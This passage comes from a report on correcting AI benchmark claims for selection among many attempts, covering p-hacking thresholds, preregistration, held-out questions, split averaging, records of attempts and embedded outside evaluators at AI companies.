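The method covers any choice among a fixed set of candidates, however the company makes it. The most important gap for AI developers is that it doesn't cover variants they improve in response to the benchmark, because those variants depend on chance in the earlier scores. An example is when an engineer reads the failures, writes a new prompt to fix them and tests again.

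When early scores determine which attempts come next, a reader can sometimes correct for every attempt the developer could have made. The developer who tuned one setting at a time made 16 of 1,296 possible attempts. The list of 1,296 was fixed in advance, so a Bonferroni correction for all of them is valid whichever ones the developer tried. It requires a lead of about 3.95 standard errors. If the engineer invents new prompts along the way, no such list exists, and no count of attempts makes the test valid.

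The leaderboard's public records do not show whether a company fixed its candidates in advance. All the audit's results therefore depend on an assumption that Yang and Chen could not check for any model.

### Thresholds that allow for p-hacking

Instead of calculating a curve for each claim, a journal or leaderboard could set one stricter threshold for everybody. McCloskey and Michaillat (2020), in *Critical Values Robust to P-hacking*, work out how strict it should be. In their model, a researcher keeps running new experiments until one is significant or the time and money run out. If S is the chance of a false alarm in one experiment, and γ is the chance of being able to complete the next experiment, then

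chance of reporting a false alarm = S/(1 − γ(1 − S)).

They estimated γ from 16 reviews that had followed medical studies from approval onwards. About 20% of the studies never started or stopped early, so γ is 0.8. With the usual threshold of 0.05, a researcher studying an effect that doesn't exist would start 4.2 experiments on average and report a false alarm 21% of the time.

A stricter threshold makes researchers try more often, because each attempt is less likely to succeed. McCloskey and Michaillat allow for this response, which raises the average number of experiments from 4.2 to 4.8. They conclude that researchers should use about one fifth of the usual significance level, or 0.01 instead of 0.05. A result must then reach 2.33 standard errors instead of 1.64 in a one-sided test, and 2.58 instead of 1.96 in a two-sided test. The journal version, published in July 2026, keeps the one-fifth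 rule.

The company's lead of 2.5 standard errors and the top leaderboard claim, at 2.61, would both pass the one-sided medical threshold of 2.33 but fail Yang and Chen's threshold of 2.68 for 27 variants with a correlation of 0.56. The two methods give different results here mainly because the medical threshold allows for about five attempts, not 27.

Five attempts is probably too low a figure for many AI evaluations, since rerunning a benchmark is usually much easier than starting another medical study. If γ were 0.99, the usual threshold would produce false alarms 84% of the time. The one-sided threshold would have to rise to about 3.28 standard errors, and researchers would then make 95 attempts on average. As γ approaches 1, the threshold grows without limit, because somebody who can always try again will eventually pass any fixed test. Nobody appears to have estimated γ for AI developers.

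The model also assumes that every attempt uses new data, but a developer usually tests all its variants on the same questions. The variants' scores are then correlated, so a lower threshold would be enough. Yang and Chen point out that studying researchers' behaviour can't reveal this correlation, because it depends on the variants.

McCloskey and Michaillat's threshold controls the average rate of false alarms among researchers who make very different numbers of attempts. That suits a journal, which has to apply one rule to thousands of papers. But by their reasoning, teams with more time and money should face a higher threshold, so a reader judging an announcement from a large AI company should use a threshold above 2.33.

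## Running evaluations so that selection can be measured

A reader who doesn't know how many attempts lie behind a score has to assume there may have been many, and so will doubt some true claims. Developers and outside evaluators can prevent this by planning a test so that luck can't favour the reported score, or by keeping records that let others work out how much luck raised it. Most of these methods need few resources, but all of them can fail.

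### Fixing the plan in advance

Preregistration means filing a dated plan before collecting any data. Medical researchers have long registered clinical trials, and psychologists took up the practice after many well-known findings failed to replicate. In *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, Vaccaro proposes a template for AI research. The researcher records the exact model version, the full text of every prompt, the sampling settings, the limit on retries and how refused or malformed answers will be handled. If a model acts as judge, the researcher also records its version and instructions. The plan can also specify branches in advance, such as a switch to harder questions if a pilot run scores above 90%.

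A researcher can still try fifteen prompts, register the one that worked and present the next run as a fair test. Vaccaro's template therefore includes a question about how many prompts and which models the researcher tried beforehand. An honest answer doesn't remove the problem on a fixed benchmark, because a prompt that happened to suit the benchmark's questions in the pilot will suit them again in the registered run.

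Horton and colleagues doubt that preregistration has much benefit when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. Vaccaro replies that cheap experiments make preregistration more necessary, because they make searching for a favorable result easier and harder to notice. She is right, but low cost also makes preregistration less effective, since anyone could run a 30-second experiment in private before registering it.

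*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) proposes that researchers settle their procedure using existing models, register it with a rule for which future models qualify, and then run it on the first qualifying model to be released. Because that model isn't available to them when they register, they can't have tuned the procedure on it.

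To test the idea, they gave models two tasks with known answers. In one, the models said whether a person or an AI had written each of 100 peer reviews from 2020, before chatbots were widely available. In the other, they said which of two consecutive days in a food diary had fewer calories, for 100 pairs of days. The researchers tried 11 configurations on 20 models from four companies and counted a false finding whenever the models' answers pointed far enough in the direction a dishonest researcher might want. The totals in the third row of the table are counts of the usable results they published.

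| | Peer reviews | Food diaries |
| --- | --- | --- |
| True value | 0% written by AI | Second day lower about 50% of the time |
| Counted as a false finding | 3% or more | 53% or more |
| Combinations of model and configuration with a false finding | 23 of 197 (12%) | 44 of 184 (24%) |
| False findings that recurred with the next model | 6 of 23 (26%) | 12 of 44 (27%) |

Thomas and colleagues emphasise that the method would have blocked nearly three quarters of the false findings, but comparing the last two rows is more informative. With the food diaries, a configuration that had produced a false finding was hardly more likely than any other to produce one with the next model, so searching for it gained the researcher almost nothing. With the peer reviews it was about twice as likely, so some configurations produce false findings with more than one model. The bar for the food diaries was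 also low, since a result from 100 pairs would have to reach 59% to be statistically significant.

They also followed their own method, registering the plan on 25 March 2026. Seven configurations had produced false findings with GPT 5.4, the latest model before that date. Only one of the seven did so with Grok 4.20, the first new model. When they built real differences into the food-diary data, the next model detected those differences about as often as a second run of the same model did.

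The main drawback is the wait, which had a median of about ten days in their data. Using a newer model without registering a plan would not give the same protection, because four of the six models released after the registration produced a false finding with at least one configuration. A researcher could still register many plans privately and publish only the one that succeeded. Registries discourage this by blocking near-identical plans or eventually making every plan public.

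The method suits outside evaluators and researchers who use a model as a judge. It is much less useful for a company announcing its own model, because the company can test that model for months before anyone else can, so a plan dated the week before the release would prove very little.

Following a detailed plan is also hard. Xu and Chen (2026), in *What Does a Harness Repair?*, report four preregistered studies of software that searches for better configurations. In the fourth, through a clerical slip, they did not store some required digital fingerprints before the first test call, so they honestly reclassified all of that study's results as descriptive rather than confirmatory.

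### Keeping questions in reserve

An evaluator can also choose the configuration on one set of questions and report its score on another. Suppose the company with twenty prompts divides its 500 questions at random, tests every prompt on 250 of them and runs only the winner on the other 250. Luck on the first 250 questions doesn't help the winner on the rest, so the second score is right on average for that prompt. The company also saves money, because it needs 5,250 answers instead of 10,000. But the standard error of the reported score rises from 2.0 to 2.8 points, and the company is less likely to find the best prompt because it chooses using only 250 questions.

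The score on the questions used for selection should not appear in the announcement, especially if there are few of them. Xu and Chen cite experiments by Hu and Tang in which software repeatedly altered a model's configuration and kept each change that raised the score. When the software used 16 questions to select changes, the final score on them was 13 to 20 points higher than accuracy on questions held back from selection. With 256 questions, the gap was far smaller.

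The protection weakens if the company reuses the reserved questions. Suppose it dislikes the reserved score and tests new prompts on the same 250 questions until it has five scores to choose from. If the five prompts are equally good and their scores have a correlation of 0.7, the best score will be about 1.8 points too high on average. Picking the best of twenty similar prompts on all 500 questions would have inflated the score by about 2 points, so four extra tests bring back most of the inflation. A company that holds its own reserved questions has to resist reusing them every time. An outside organisation can prevent reuse by keeping the questions and scoring each model once, as Kaggle did with its final rankings, but it then has to pay for new questions as the old ones become known.

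Testing on fresh questions also can't reveal a fault that affects old and new questions alike. Xu and Chen started from a search that had found a better configuration for a small model trained on ageing research, and the gain held up on fresh questions. Later audits found that the program had been sending the model the correct answer to each question as part of the conversation. Xu and Chen then planted known faults in their software, one at a time, and tested whether the distorted result would recur on fresh questions. It did in 9 of the 20 cases they could evaluate.

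A gain can even be real and repeatable but still worthless. For a larger model, Qwen3-14B, two of the configurations that the software found scored 34 points above a simple baseline with the model's reasoning switched off. Their accuracy was 54.0% and 54.5%, but always giving the same answer would have scored 53.9%. This comparison is easy, and an evaluator should make it before worrying about selection.

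### Averaging over many splits

A score on held-out questions depends partly on how the questions happen to be split. In the MMLU-Pro experiments by Zhang and colleagues, the default prompt for Qwen2-7B scored 25.7% on maths, and the best prompt from one small search scored 26.5% on all the evaluation questions. When they chose a prompt on one part of the questions and scored it on the rest, a single split gave 21.7%, which would suggest that tuning had done serious harm, but the average over ten splits was 25.3%.

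Their method, SIREN, builds on such averages. The developer first searches for prompts using a separate set of questions, then freezes a shortlist. The model answers every question in an evaluation pool with each shortlisted prompt. The evaluator randomly divides the pool in half, chooses a prompt using one half, scores it on the other, and repeats this with ten different divisions.

The table shows one split for an invented shortlist of three prompts and a pool of 200 questions.

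| Prompt | First half | Second half | All 200 questions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 76% | 72% | 74% |
| B | 73% | 73% | 73% |
| C | 70% | 66% | 68% |

A developer who reported the best overall score would announce 74%. Prompt A scores highest on the first half of the split and gets 72% on the second. If the halves swap roles, prompt B scores highest on the second half and gets 73% on the first. The 72% and 73% average to 72.5%, which is 1.5 points below the announced score.

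SIREN differs from this simple version because it doesn't pick a single winner. It gives each prompt a weight that depends on its score s in the half used for choosing:

weight = exp(s/τ)/(sum of exp(s/τ) over the shortlist).

Zhang and colleagues set τ to 1 and write scores as fractions, which makes the weights nearly equal. In the example, the weights are 34.3%, 33.3% and 32.3%, and the weighted score on the second half is 70.4%, compared with a plain average of 70.3%. The method therefore estimates how a prompt picked almost at random from the shortlist would do. A customer who will get the winning prompt needs an estimate for that prompt instead. Reducing τ to 0.01 would give prompt A 95% of the weight and produce a score of 72.0%.

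Simply picking the winning prompt can make confidence intervals less reliable. When two prompts are almost tied, a few questions can change which one wins, and the usual way of calculating an interval works badly with such jumps. In Zhang and colleagues' simulations, intervals contained the true value as little as 89.8% of the time when the winner was simply picked, compared with 93.7% to 96.0% for the weighted version. Evaluators who use the weighted version should state τ, because readers can't interpret the score without it.

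The extra splits take very little compute because they reuse saved answers. Most of the compute goes into running the whole shortlist on the whole pool. Averaging over splits doesn't add new questions, so if the pool is unusually easy for the model, every split will be too. The statistical guarantee covers only the frozen shortlist. If the developer compiled the shortlist after looking at scores on the evaluation pool, chance has already influenced what made the list, and adding splits can't correct for that.

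### Reporting all the results

A developer can avoid choosing a single score by reporting the results for all the prompts and random seeds it tried, with the lowest, median and highest scores. Customers who write their own prompts learn more from this range than from the highest score alone. The report should list seeds and prompts separately, since only the differences between prompts can reflect more than chance.

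Vaccaro suggests preregistering the whole set of models, prompts and settings, together with a rule for combining the results, such as an average or the worst case. The researcher would have to report every result. Testing three models and reporting all three gives better evidence than testing six and reporting the three that worked.

Thomas and colleagues are sceptical of robustness checks that researchers choose themselves, since a result can look stable across a hand-picked set. A developer could test near-copies of its favourite prompt to make the range of scores look narrow, or give a rival's model a few poor prompts to lower its average. Choosing the prompts before seeing any scores keeps the results from influencing the choice, but it doesn't ensure that the prompts are sensible, so an outsider could supply some of them.

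The range of estimates from different reasonable analyses can be much more informative than an ordinary error bar. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how fast Anthropic's models are improving. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR calculated from benchmark scores that progress since October 2025 had been 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. A reader who saw only the interval would think a figure close to 1 was very unlikely, although one reasonable analysis gave 1.1.

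### A short record of attempts

All these methods work better if the developer keeps a log from the first run. Current reporting rules mostly do not cover abandoned attempts, but a nine-line table would be enough to disclose them. The example below uses invented entries for the company that announced 75%.

| Item | Company's entry |
| --- | --- |
| Headline result | 75% on 500 programming questions |
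| Model variants | 3 trained, 1 tested on this benchmark |
| Checkpoints | Last one only |
| Configurations | 20 prompts, 1 tool setup, 1 answer parser |
| Rule for choosing | Highest score on the same 500 questions |
| Runs averaged | 1 per prompt |
| Range of scores | 68% to 75%, median 71% |
| Disagreement | Two prompts differed on 13% of questions, on average |
| Benchmarks run | 14, of which the announcement covers 6, all of them leads over the rival |

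The rule for choosing tells the reader that the 75% includes some luck. The number of prompts and the disagreement between them give its likely size. For twenty attempts, the expected excess is 1.87 standard errors, so the formula for attempts on the same questions gives

1.87 × √(0.13/(2 × 500)) = 0.021,

or about 2.1 points on average if the prompts are equally good. In the company's case, luck added 3 points, which nobody could learn from the record alone.

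The last line may matter most, because an equally good model would lead on about seven of the 14 by chance. Leading on six is therefore no evidence that the new model is better in general, unless some of the leads are large.

To keep the record comparable between companies, every run that produced a benchmark score should count, even if the score covers only some of the questions. Runs that crashed before producing a score can be left out. Excluding them addresses the objection that reporting the total number of runs would penalize teams for testing their software. However, an engineer can learn a lot from reading a few answers before any score exists, and the count would miss this.

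Software can fill in most of the lines, so keeping the record takes little work if the team starts early. Reconstructing it months later would be slow and unreliable. Xu and Chen logged every deviation from their plans and what they had already seen when they made it. A company could record what it had seen by dating every new prompt or parser, which would show whether the change came before or after the scores.

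### Who could check the record

A developer can leave attempts out of its log without readers knowing. Vaccaro accepts that dishonest researchers can lie, but argues that a written record makes lying riskier. Lying is riskier still if someone independent can compare the record with the company's systems, and in late 2026 a few outsiders began working inside AI companies.

In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR. A Ukrainian news report, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), describes the terms. The six METR researchers get company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk teams. Anthropic can't veto what they publish, but it can require them to remove information in narrow categories set in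 advance, such as customer data or details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified.

With that access, METR could probably count attempts. Bot Mutiny reports that its staff had already reviewed internal benchmark data for the assessment of Anthropic's progress during eleven weeks at the company. But the arrangement is meant to assess risks and safety practices, and the number of prompts behind a coding score has little to do with either. That number would be more relevant for a safety result, such as a low harm rate that Anthropic cites as a reason to release a model.

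The assessment of Anthropic's progress also shows how much a company can withhold. METR writes that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. For that report, Anthropic could remove any non-public information, a broader right than the one in the October terms. METR could say that Anthropic had removed information and whether METR's findings depended on it, and it listed the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

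A UK parliamentary committee then asked about the basis for the removals. In a letter of 4 December, White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, replied that the information was commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers. White said the company could not give the committee the full report, and accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". A count of attempts would reveal much less than the evidence Anthropic removed, although the company might object to publishing exact numbers of checkpoints. If it did, METR could confirm that the company's record was accurate without printing every entry.

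OpenAI's arrangements are more limited. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names four assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. They will look at the alignment of OpenAI's models, and at its safeguards and monitoring systems. OpenAI can remove confidential information from their reports and ask them to delay publication.

Transluce, a research organisation that studies the behaviour of AI systems, has the task closest to counting attempts. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that Transluce staff will spend six weeks on site reviewing the scope and quality of OpenAI's internal alignment evaluations. They could compare the tests OpenAI ran with those in its system cards to see how much OpenAI left out. They would learn less about capability benchmarks, which are outside their task.

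Apollo Research, which studies whether models scheme, will have six people at OpenAI for four months to examine models during training, in evaluations and in use within the company. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes access with agreed limits and a right to explain those limits publicly. In September, its *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) had argued that testing only the final checkpoint misses dangers that arise earlier. Such testing also misses selection, because an evaluator who receives one finished model can't tell how many others the company compared it with.

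OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) praises the choice of assessors and the planned investigations but agrees that they fall short of the promise.

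An assessor could check a company's record of attempts with far less access than an employee has. They could pick three benchmarks from an announcement, ask for the list of computing jobs that used them in the six months before the release, and compare the number of jobs with the number of attempts the company recorded. This might take a few days, and it would make it hard for a company to hide that it had run four hundred attempts and reported twenty. The check would miss runs on machines outside the company's main systems, and a job list doesn't show why an engineer preferred one prompt to another.
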